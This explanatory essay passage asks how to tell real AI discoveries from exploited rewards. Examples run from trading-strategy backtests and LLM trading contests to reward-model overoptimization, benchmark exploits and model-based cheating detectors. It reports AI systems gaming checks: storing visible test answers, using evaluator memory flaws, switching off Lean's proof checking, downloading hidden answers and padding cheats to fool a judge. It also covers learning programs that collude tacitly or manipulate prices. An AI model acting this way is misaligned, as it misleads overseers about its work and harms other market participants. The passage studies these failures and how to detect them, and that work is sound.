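Academic finance provides a large natural test, because researchers have published hundreds of ways to predict which shares will do well. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 such predictors. Returns from trading on them were 26 percent lower in the years after the original data ended and 58 percent lower after publication. A strategy that earned 10 percent a year in the original study would earn 7.4 percent and then 4.2 percent. The first drop is a rough upper limit on how much selection had inflated the results. The further drop suggests that investors read the papers and competed the profit away. Even a real discovery in finance can therefore stop working once others know about it, while a Go move such as Move 37 loses less, if any, of its strength.

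In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann searched 29,000 accounting ratios by brute force and kept those that passed a simple significance test. About half of their predictive power remained in later data, much as it did for published predictors, which had been peer reviewed and often had a theory behind them. If all the ratios had been worthless, more than a thousand would still have passed by luck, but none of their average predictive power should have remained. In *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) applied a form of shrinkage to 153 published predictors and concluded that most of them replicate. It therefore seems more common for published studies to overstate a real effect than to report one that doesn't exist.

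A cautious trader who expects any backtest to lose half its return in live trading is close to these results. That expectation works as a prior and is a good reason to shrink the estimated return, but it can't show which strategies are bad because it applies equally to all of them. The trader adds more by asking how many versions the developers tried, or by pointing out that nobody could have bought at the prices in the backtest.

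### Records with real money

Developers cannot fit a strategy to prices that do not exist yet, so live trading avoids much of the selection problem. But live records are often very short. The first season of Alpha Arena, a contest run by the research lab Nof1, lasted a little over two weeks and ended in November 2025. Six large language models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 of real money, and no humans intervened, according to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* reports that Qwen3 Max gained $2,232 and DeepSeek $489, while the other four lost between $3,081 and $6,267. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the same two winners but gives different amounts for the losers. Performance suffered partly because the models traded too often and fees wiped out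 their small gains.

An annual Sharpe ratio calculated from a 17-day record has a standard error of nearly 5, and the best of six worthless traders would average a ratio of about 6. The ranking is therefore almost meaningless as a measure of skill. HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* describes another contest, in which ten models traded currencies for six weeks. Qwen was again among the leaders, but DeepSeek was among those with substantial losses. Longer contests have a milder version of the same problem. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran 21 models for 50 trading days, and over that period the best of 21 worthless traders would average a ratio of about 4.

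A larger study, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), avoids selecting only winners by reporting on all 3,505 accounts it followed. In these accounts, copies of one language model traded their users' real money for 21 days in early 2026. Only 16.2 percent of the accounts finished with a profit. Each trade carried a 2.3 percent fee, which would make most short-term strategies unprofitable. A second group of several hundred agents traded from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. By late July they had lost about $217,000 in total, and they would have lost $148,000 even without fees.

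In one four-day comparison, the second group of agents made money on 41 percent of completed trades, compared with 50 percent for ordinary human traders on the same exchange. The human sample came from a leaderboard, so it may have over-represented successful traders. Still, Barton and colleagues found no sign that either group of agents could predict prices.

They also found that the agents' choices depended on how the software displayed the market. It listed the three coins that had risen most, and the agents bought the third-ranked coin about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not listed, although market conditions for the two were much the same. A sepsis policy that changes with the random seed has a similar fault. *When Agents Trade* (2025), a two-month live test, likewise reports that replacing the language model changed the results less than replacing the software around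 it.

Professional funds have longer records but publish less about how they trade. Bridgewater's $5 billion fund that uses AI to make investment decisions returned 11.9 percent in 2025, according to a news report by Anirban Sen. The firm's flagship fund returned 33 percent and the S&P 500 share index about 17 percent. Comparing returns alone ignores risk, and the Sharpe ratio, which adjusts returns for risk, has a standard error of about 1 with only one year of data. None of these results rules out skilled AI traders, especially since newer models have replaced those in the 2025 contests.

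### Steady gains before a rare loss

A strategy can also have a long, spotless record because it rarely loses but loses a great deal when it does. Suppose it earns an excess return of 0.5 percent in 99 months out of 100 and loses 60 percent in the other. Its expected monthly return is

0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 60 = −0.105 percent.

A trader can earn steady returns by selling insurance against a market crash, collecting a small premium every month and paying out heavily when the crash comes. If the chance of a crash is 1 percent each month, the chance of 60 good months in a row is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 percent. The trader would then have five flawless years to show investors. The chance of ten flawless years is about 30 percent.

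The Sharpe ratio makes this strategy look excellent. In a record without the bad month, the returns never vary, so the standard deviation is zero and the ratio is infinite. If small fluctuations gave the good months a standard deviation of 0.5 percent, the annual ratio would be about 3.5. The true ratio, including the bad month, is −0.06. Searching for the highest ratio adds to the problem, because it favours strategies of this kind whose loss has not yet happened. The deflated Sharpe ratio offers little protection, since its skewness and kurtosis are estimated from the same record, which doesn't include the loss.

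In this example the high ratio is an estimation error. But the Sharpe ratio can also be a bad reward when the data are complete, because it penalises unusually large gains as well as losses. A fund with excess returns of 2, 2, 2 and 30 percent in four years has an average of 9 percent, a standard deviation of 12.1 percent and a Sharpe ratio of 0.74. If the manager gave away most of the last gain, leaving a return of 6 percent for that year, the ratio would rise to 1.73. A program trained to maximise the Sharpe ratio could likewise learn to sell its chance of a large gain for a small, steady premium.

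Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch (2007) addressed this in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures*. They wanted a score that managers could not expect to raise without real information about prices. For monthly data their measure is

Θ = [12 / (1 − a)] × ln(average of x^(1 − a)),

where x is the growth of the fund in a month divided by the growth of a safe investment, and a sets how strongly the measure penalises risk. With a = 3, an ordinary month in the crash-insurance example contributes 1.005⁻² = 0.99 to the average and the disastrous month contributes 0.4⁻² = 6.25. Over 100 typical months Θ is −0.25, equivalent to a certain loss of about 22 percent a year relative to the safe investment. In the example of the fund that gives away its best year, the score would fall, because a larger gain always raises Θ.

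This measure corrects the reward but does not make up for missing data. It rates five years without a loss as equivalent to a guaranteed gain of about 6 percent a year, because no formula can penalise a loss that is not in the record.

A small share of positions caused most of the losses among the trading agents that Barton and colleagues studied. The agents traded with borrowed money, and the exchange could *liquidate* a position, closing it by force, when losses had used up most of the trader's own stake. Only 3.2 percent of 6,400 positions in the second group were liquidated, but they accounted for 74 percent of the money lost on losing positions. The agents typically borrowed as heavily in volatile markets as in calm ones, and the share of positions liquidated rose from 0.7 percent in the calmest sixth of cases to 4.3 percent in the most volatile sixth. Agents that worked out in advance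 how far the price could move before liquidation took the same risks anyway, and more of their positions were liquidated.

A cautious trader's objection is especially useful here because it can add information that the trading record lacks. Someone who remembers an earlier crash can ask how much the strategy would lose if prices fell by 20 percent in a day and nobody wanted to buy. The developers can answer from the positions the strategy holds, without waiting for a crash. An objection that names no event is much weaker, because any strategy could fail somehow and refusing them all also has a cost.

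### Real profit by unwanted means

Sometimes the estimated profit is right, but the way the algorithm earns it is a problem. Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth 1 more than its usual price, and each unit they buy raises the price by 1. If each buys a third of a unit, the price rises by two thirds and each earns 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.111. Neither can earn more by changing only their own purchase, so this is the competitive outcome. If each buys only a quarter, each earns 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125. Either one could then earn 0.141 by buying three eighths instead, which would reduce the other's profit to 0.094. Human traders would normally need an agreement, or at least some trust, to keep to a quarter.

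Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put learning programs into a more elaborate version of this market. It also contains a market maker, who sets the price, and a noise trader, who buys and sells at random. Each program keeps a table of the value Q of every order size in every situation. After each trade it updates one entry:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + γ × highest Q in the next situation).

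The researchers set α to 0.01 and the discount factor γ to 0.95. The programs received the asset's current value, its previous value and the previous price, and could not communicate. With little random trading, two programs settled about three quarters of the way from competition to a perfect cartel, and their profits were about 10 percent above the competitive level. In the simple example, going three quarters of the way from 0.111 to 0.125 gives nearly the same gain, 9.4 percent.

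The programs held back for different reasons in different markets. When random trading was light, a large price move signaled that someone had traded aggressively. Both programs then traded aggressively for a while, which cut their profits, and later returned to smaller orders. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

In noisier markets, prices revealed too little for this to work, but the programs still made extra profit through what the researchers call "artificial stupidity". When a large order lost a lot of money by bad luck, a program gave such orders a low value and rarely tried them again, so it never corrected the estimate. An order that did well by luck got an inflated value, but the program kept using it and soon corrected the estimate. As a result, both programs traded too cautiously. Their profits were real because both made the same error, and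 a trader who noticed it could have taken some of that profit.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and these programs made none. This is a fair point about the word, and it matters in law because, as Dou and colleagues note, antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent, so existing rules may not cover such behaviour. But whatever the behaviour is called, the extra profit comes from other people in the market, and prices become less accurate. A stronger reason for doubt is that the programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle, in a market whose rules never changed. A real market would probably change before then, although firms can train programs in simulators.

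Manipulation is a clearer case, since it is generally illegal. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) used reinforcement learning to model *spoofing*, in which a trader places orders to mislead others and cancels them before they go through. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tested whether a program could find a manipulative strategy using only ordinary purchases and sales.

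The simulated market lasts 21 steps, and the agent must begin and end with no holdings. A purchase of size v permanently raises the price by 0.0001 × v^0.1, and a sale of the same size lowers it by the same amount. Because the exponent is small, a trade 20 times as large moves the price only 1.35 times as far. Buying in many small trades therefore raises the price much more than selling the same total in one large trade lowers it. The agent also pays a temporary cost of 0.0003 × v² on each trade.

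Suppose a trader buys 0.07 units at each of the first 20 steps and sells all 1.4 units at the last step. The sale price is about 0.0008 above the average purchase price, for a gain of 0.0011. The temporary costs come to 0.0006, which leaves a profit of about 0.0005. Apart from the trader's own influence, the price in this market moves at random, so all of the expected profit comes from the trader's purchases pushing the price up.

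After 500 practice rounds, the learning agent did much the same thing, buying for 20 steps and then selling everything. In 1,000 fresh simulations with medium price swings, it earned an average of 0.0005. A conventional method that knew the form of the market's equations but estimated their parameters from 5,000 sample orders earned 0.0001. The conventional method did better when prices were calmer, and no method made a statistically significant profit when they were more volatile.

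Tsaknaki and colleagues connect the result to reward misspecification, because a reward for trading profit doesn't depend on how the agent makes that profit. However, their published reward formula credits the agent for buying, even though buying costs money, and when the researchers reversed the sign, the agent sold first instead. Selling first and buying back later exploits the same market weakness, and the researchers measured the cash profit separately. The formula may still have pushed the agent towards trading in one direction, so the result is weaker evidence that a program would find the scheme from profit alone.

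For a firm that wants only legal profit, both the collusion and the manipulation can involve a reward error without any estimation error. A cautious trader who recognises the buying pattern and says "we don't do that" is supplying a missing part of the true objective, as the fusion physicists did when they ruled out the use of certain coils. A good backtest doesn't answer this objection, because the trader isn't making a forecast. The firm may conclude that a particular objection is only habit, but it has to base that conclusion on how the strategy makes its money and who loses it.

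## Which tests separate a discovery from an exploited score?

A trading firm can study how a strategy makes money by reading its trades. That gets harder when a policy takes millions of actions or writes more code than anyone can read. Dharna and colleagues point out that the same optimisation produces both breakthroughs and exploits, so watching the training doesn't help much either. An overseer can still test the policy, the reward and the scoring software. Many recent tests come from work on language models, where researchers can repeat the training and change one thing at a time.

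### Tracking a held-out measure

A held-out measure is a measure of success that played no part in training or selecting the policy. The test is to optimise the policy by increasing amounts and compare the reward with the held-out measure at each stage. If both keep rising, the policy is probably getting better at the real task. If the reward rises while the held-out measure falls, the policy is exploiting a difference between the two.

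Developers of language models often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then optimise the language model for the reward model's score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when this optimisation goes too far. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its comparisons of pairs of answers, then optimised the language model for a proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

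The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n*, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the policy from its starting point by a distance d, where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score closely followed the formula

gold score = d × (α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 22,000 gives d = 3, and by then a quarter of the gain has gone. The researchers settled on the formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tried 60,000.

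A fall in the gold score is more informative than a rise smaller than the proxy's. If the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise, part of the winner's proxy score is luck, as with the best backtest, so the gold score rises by less than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues show that it still rises, provided the noise is normally distributed or stays within narrow limits. A falling gold score therefore suggests a systematic fault, such as a type of answer that the proxy overrates.

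More human feedback makes a better proxy, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a much larger gold model and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, which increases only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that range.

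Their theory also puts a ceiling on the true gain. If the quality of possible answers varies independently and normally with standard deviation σ, the average gain cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here K is the limit on d², and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. With 600 comparisons and p = 0.01, the ceiling is about 2.3σ however hard anyone optimises. If developers estimated a gain of 4σ from that much feedback, over two fifths of the estimated gain would have to be error. Real answers won't fit these assumptions exactly, but the calculation shows why a large promised gain needs a lot of evidence about what people want.

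The test can falsely reassure if true performance drops suddenly as agents become more capable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty rewards in four simulated settings and varied their capability, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks. True performance fell in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them. On a simulated motorway, small networks learned to merge by slowing the other cars slightly, but networks above a certain size stopped the merging cars altogether. Testing only the small networks would not have revealed this.

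In a simulated epidemic, the reward covered public health and the economy but left out political cost. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because restrictions without visible signs of infection might cause unrest. A public-health expert might call the same policy an insight. Researchers can't resolve that disagreement with the held-out measure, because someone must first decide whether the true objective includes political cost.

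*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to AI agents that write software. Each of its 30 tasks has visible tests, which check one feature at a time, and hidden tests, which combine features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. A program that meets the written specification should pass both sets. Nearly all the agents' programs passed almost all the visible tests, but many failed hidden ones. The largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on tasks whose reference solution had over 25,000. Giving agents more attempts to improve their programs did not reliably close the gap.

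Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but it also includes ordinary failure. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just stored the answers to the visible tests. In other programs, features worked separately but broke when combined, which can happen to an honest programmer too. Weaker models had larger gaps, as you would expect if combining features was too difficult for them. A large gap shows that the visible score overstates the program's quality, but someone has to read the code to find out why.

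The curve does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so optimising it does no harm. In other cases the decline starts immediately, or the held-out measure never moves. In one experiment, changing a model's instructions raised a score for its reasoning from 23.1 to 80.0 percent because the model copied the expected wording, but its precision in identifying defects did not improve. Exploitation can also decrease with optimisation. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) found that as agents repeatedly rewrote their own software, they cheated less often on a type of programming task that was not used to select them.

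The measure is often the weak point in these tests. Gao and colleagues' gold standard was another model, so a rising gold score would not prove that people liked the answers better. A held-out measure also stops being an independent check once developers use it to choose policies.

### Changing the reward and training again

When people suspect a particular fault, they can remove it and retrain the policy, as the fusion team did when it removed the auxiliary coils. If the new policy keeps most of the old one's advantage, the fault probably didn't cause it.

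Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used this comparison as a baseline. They trained a small language model to solve programming problems in the same environment with and without a loophole that let it replace the function that tested its code. With the loophole and no monitoring, the model learned to cheat in all ten training runs on the standard problems. When an AI judge was used to penalise suspected cheating, most runs still ended in cheating, and the model was far worse at writing correct code than when it had trained without the loophole.

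A gentler version of the test changes the weight of a term in the reward. Take the earlier example of a policy that earns 12 points but causes damage worth 6, while the experts earn 7 and cause none. If the reward counts the damage with weight w, the policy's advantage is 5 − 6w, which reaches zero when w is 5/6. The overseer therefore only needs to know whether the damage is worth more or less than five sixths of the estimate. Retraining with the penalty may also produce a policy that earns 11 points and does no damage, which would show that most of the original advantage did not require the damage.

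Closing one loophole may only lead a policy to exploit another. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems with another model as the only judge of its answers. Some judges accepted nonsense, such as a single "{" or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. In four runs the researchers blocked one of these patterns with a fixed rule, and the policy exploited a different one. A score that stays high after a fix is therefore weak evidence of insight unless a held-out measure also stays high.

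An advantage can also disappear after a fix even if the policy had made a real discovery. Some learned sepsis policies changed when researchers altered only the random seed, so a fair comparison needs several runs with the old reward and several with the new one. The fix may also block a legitimate method along with the exploit. For example, removing the tokamak's auxiliary coils ruled out gentle uses of them as well as the one that strained the machine.

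### Asking people about behaviour that has not happened

Retraining requires a suspected flaw in the reward. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed a way to find one before a policy goes into use. Their program first learns from random exploration how its surroundings respond to actions. It then generates a sequence of actions with a very high predicted reward, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. If the person dislikes behavior with a high predicted reward, the reward model is wrong, and the labels help to correct it. The process repeats until the person is satisfied.

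To invent a course of action τ, the program maximises

J(τ) + λ × log p(τ),

where J is the predicted reward and p is the probability of τ under the program's model of the world. If the constant λ is too small, the program invents impossible events that nobody can judge. If it is too large, the program shows only ordinary behaviour and misses the exploit. The program also invents behaviour with a very low predicted reward, behaviour unlike anything it has shown before, and behaviour on which several copies of the reward model disagree.

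In a simple navigation task, agents trained this way never entered an unsafe area, while agents trained by older methods failed 75 percent of the time. But the labels came from simulated users who always knew the right answer, whereas many real experts would probably have labelled AlphaGo's move 37 a mistake. The method is more useful when the harm is visible in the outcome. A doctor may be unsure about an unusual dose but will recognise fluid in a patient's lungs, which is why trajectory inspection turned up useful cases.

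Lyu and colleagues looked for bad behaviour in advance without asking anyone to label it. They listed 14 patterns of nonsense answer and measured how often the policy produced each one before training and how often the judge accepted it. With 256 answers per training step, a pattern's *exposure* is

256 × (share of answers with the pattern) × (share of those the judge accepts).

A pattern that appears in 4 percent of answers and fools the judge 60 percent of the time has an exposure of about 6. One that appears in only 0.3 percent of answers but fools the judge 90 percent of the time has an exposure of 0.7. In the 12 main training runs where exploitation occurred, the policy always exploited the pattern with the highest exposure first. The pattern that fooled the judge most often came first in only six. An overseer who looks only for the judge's worst weakness may therefore miss the pattern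 the policy exploits first.

The study is partly artificial because the researchers first taught the model to produce these patterns more often. The original model had produced them only 19 times in 174,760 answers. The method also cannot predict loopholes missing from the list.

All 12 cases of exploitation involved problems that the policy could rarely solve. The training method compares several answers to the same problem, so when nearly all of them fail, a nonsense answer that the judge wrongly accepts scores well above the rest and is strongly reinforced. Wong and colleagues likewise found that easier problems reduced the share of unmonitored runs that ended in cheating from 100 to 60 percent. A discovery would appear as sudden success on problems the policy could not solve before, but exploitation is also most likely on those problems.

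### Strengthening the checker

Sometimes the score comes from faulty software. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write *kernels*, small programs that perform operations such as multiplying tables of numbers on a graphics processor. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, quotes the company's claim that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard ones. An outside user examined some of them and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the check for correct results in a number of cases. Sakana AI acknowledged the problem within days, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

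Researchers using KernelBench, a popular set of kernel-writing tasks, found a similar flaw. The evaluation software ran a trusted program to get the right answer and then ran the new kernel. *Kevin* (2025) explains that the new kernel could receive the memory the trusted program had used, with the right answer still in it, so a kernel that calculated only part of the result would pass. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* also describes kernels that did nothing and passed because of reused memory. Running the new kernel first removes this flaw.

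The company's researchers later published a stricter evaluation, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Their reworked system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but the average fell to 1.49 when they excluded tasks with known faults. Some of the false speed-ups had been as high as 50 to 120 times. Roughly three quarters of the apparent improvement disappeared, although the comparison is inexact because the remaining tasks may have been harder to speed up. The system still made real gains on a new benchmark that varied the inputs and starting conditions, where its best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard versions.

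The main risk with a stronger checker is that it closes only the gaps its designers know about. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports kernels that put off the calculation until the correctness check, after the timer had stopped, and others that did their work outside what the timer measured. Its developers added checks for both. They also compare each kernel with the fastest time the hardware allows. This helps even against unknown tricks, because a kernel that seems to beat that limit must be faulty or wrongly timed. The AI Clinician's near-perfect estimate deserved suspicion for a similar reason.

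These false speed-ups count as either reward error or estimation error, depending on how the reward is defined, but the fix is the same. If the reward is the benchmark's score, the kernels did achieve it, and the reward was wrong. If the reward is the speed of a correct kernel, the benchmark measured that speed badly.

Some results are so easy to check that a program can hardly score well without solving the problem. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) gives an example from FunSearch, a system that has a language model write many programs and keeps those whose output scores best. One task was to find a large *cap set*, a collection of points with no three on a line. Here each point has eight coordinates, all 0, 1 or 2, and three different points form a line if their values in every coordinate add up to a multiple of 3. The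 largest previously known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

A program could inflate its score by listing a point twice or including all three points of a forbidden line, but a short check catches both. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so the checker only has to go through the 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third point is never in the set. The check works however strange the program is, even if nobody understands why the program works. A kernel can't be checked this completely, because no test can try every possible input.

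### Proving the result

A proof can cover every input. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI had published AI-generated algorithms that month for multiplying whole numbers and computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. For an input of length n, the algorithms take very slightly fewer than n log n steps. David Harvey explains in his note on the multiplication algorithm (October 2026) that researchers had widely believed n log n to be the best possible for multiplication. No number of test runs could have settled the disagreement, because the bound describes how the number of steps grows for inputs of any length.

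On 24 November OpenAI proved that about n × √(log n) operations are enough to compute the Fourier transform of n values in the standard *linear-circuit* model, and that no method in that model can use substantially fewer. Each operation in the model combines earlier values by adding them and multiplying by fixed numbers. Andreas Maier reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal...* (December 2026) that the result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a small core program checks every logical step.

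A machine-checked proof establishes, with no estimation error, that the stated theorem follows from the stated definitions. Readers do not need to trust the system that found the proof, and an unusual method is no longer a reason to doubt the theorem.

But the theorem must be the one people wanted. With a million values, log n is about 20 (using base 2) and its square root about 4.5, so the new bound suggests roughly 4.5 million operations instead of 20 million. The bound leaves out constant factors, which could make the new method slower at any practical size. Someone who wants faster audio software therefore needs to time the method as well as have the proof.

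A badly written statement can also allow a useless program to pass. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts lists, along with a proof that the output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The statement also has to say that the output contains the same items as the input. This is reward misspecification with the statement as the proxy.

The check also needs protection from the agent. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to prove a theorem in Lean. The agent submitted a file that switched off part of Lean's checking and then presented an invalid proof. The scoring system rebuilt the project from scratch but used the settings in the submitted file, so it gave the agent full marks. An overseer should therefore rerun the check with settings that the agent cannot change, and have someone who knows the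 subject read the theorem and its definitions.

Most policies will never have a proof of this kind. Nobody can prove mathematically that a dose of vasopressor is good for a patient, because how patients respond is uncertain.

### Using a model as the judge

When there are too many runs for people to read, developers can use a language model to look for signs of cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and used two language models to judge whether each improvement was genuine. They classified 57 percent of runs as reward hacking, with rates from 21 to 76 percent across agents, though these figures are only as accurate as the models' judgments.

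Studies that compare model judges with human labels give reason for caution. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) uses 517 records of programming sessions, about half of which contained cheating. The best model scored 63 percent when it could compare several sessions, but only 45 percent when it judged them one at a time. These are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the cheating and honest sessions. Tossing a coin for each session would score about 50 percent. Newer models may do better, and a language model wrote the sessions to be hard to judge.

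How well a judge can tell a discovery from an exploited score depends heavily on the evidence available. Zheng and colleagues tested detectors on 456 real sessions that people had labelled. A detector using only the transcript of the agent's actions was right 36 percent of the time. Their own system, which also used records from the computers running the test, was right 96 percent of the time. In one task, an agent had to match customer records that belonged to the same person or firm. One run did this from the data supplied, while another downloaded the hidden answers from a public website and converted them to the required format. Both got full marks, so only evidence of where the answers came from could distinguish them.

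Even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose it catches 70 percent of cheating runs and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ones. If 50 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, it flags 35 of those and about 48 honest ones. If 600 do, it flags 420 of those and 20 honest ones. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate in the first case and fairly strong evidence of cheating in the second.

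A judge becomes much less reliable when a policy trains against it. Wong and colleagues set their judge so that it wrongly flagged about 5 percent of honest answers, and penalised the policy whenever the judge flagged an answer as cheating. Over training, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent because the policy learned to surround its cheating with reassuring material. For example, 29 percent of its cheating answers included explanations after the code, compared with 5 percent without the judge. Three other judges not used in training lost between 30 and 34 percent of their accuracy on the same answers, so checking with another model would not have helped much.

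Wong and colleagues also simulated judges that made mistakes at random. A simulated judge that was right only 70 percent of the time prevented cheating at least as well as the real judges, which had been more accurate before training. This is because a policy can learn to exploit predictable mistakes but not random ones. An overseer choosing a judge should therefore consider how it performs against a policy that has learned to fool it. The overseer should also keep at least one measure out of training.

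### What each test can detect

Some tests can detect reward error, some estimation error, and some both. If developers picked the policy from many candidates, they also need to correct for luck, for example with the deflated Sharpe ratio.

| Test | Reward error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Track a held-out measure | Detects it if the measure is closer to the true objective than the reward is | Detects it if the measure comes from new cases or real use |
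| Change the reward and retrain | Detects faults that someone already suspects | Mostly misses it, unless the fix is to a simulator or the results vary between random seeds |
| Judge hypothetical behaviour | Detects harm that people can recognise | Can expose implausible predictions, but does not measure the error |
| Strengthen the checker | Detects faults in the scoring rules | Detects faulty measurements, such as bad timing |
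| Prove the result | Misses it if the theorem leaves out something people want | Removes it for the exact claim proved |
| Use a model as judge | Flags likely exploits, with many mistakes if the evidence is thin | May notice a bug in the test, but does not estimate real performance |

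## Does an explanation show that the policy is right?

An overseer who cannot run these tests can still ask for the reasons behind a policy. Experts object to a strange action because they see no reason for it. If they change their minds once they see the reasoning, the policy presumably reflects something they missed. Chess and Go players have learned a good deal from programs in roughly this way. But people also accept wrong answers when the argument is persuasive, and some good moves may have no explanation a person could follow.

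### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched its neural network for ideas that human players lacked. The network turns each position into thousands of numbers, called activations. The researchers represented a *concept* as a list of weights v for these numbers, with most of the weights at zero. They took a line of play that AlphaZero had chosen and a worse line from the same search, and looked for weights that satisfied

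v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations in the chosen line and the worse line, and the dot means multiplying each weight by its activation and adding up the results. The weights pick out something the plan increases, such as piece activity. Reversing the inequality picks out something the plan avoids.

Fewer than 2 in 100 candidate concepts passed both of the researchers' filters. They first tried to teach each concept to an early version of AlphaZero, using some positions for training and others for testing, and this removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the rest because patterns from human games described them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did.

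Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
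| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 to 47 percent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. With four players, this is only a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues accept, and the players may have learned only to expect odd moves. A second group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions could have tested this. The researchers did not make that comparison with the grandmasters, but they did with the early version of AlphaZero, which learned more from the concept positions.

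A larger limitation is that the study counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. It therefore measured how well the players had learned the policy. The evidence that the policy is good came from outside the study, mainly from AlphaZero's record of winning. If AlphaZero had a blind spot like KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, players who learned it would have scored higher.

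### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have been learning from programs for years. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used KataGo to score 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Each move's score is 100 minus the difference, in percentage points, between the win rate of KataGo's choice and that of the human move. If KataGo's choice would win 52 percent of the time and the human move 49 percent, the human move scores 97. The average quality of professionals' moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017.

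Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before 2016, the first new move in a game was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reports that new moves became better than familiar ones, but in the study's own figures they were still slightly worse.

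To test whether the players were memorising the programs' moves without understanding them, Shin and colleagues removed the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 percent of the total. The remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, and nearly every game has reached a new position by move 21, so the players had evidently learned something they could apply to unfamiliar positions. But as in the chess study, a program graded the moves, so a mistake that players had picked up from KataGo would have counted as an improvement.

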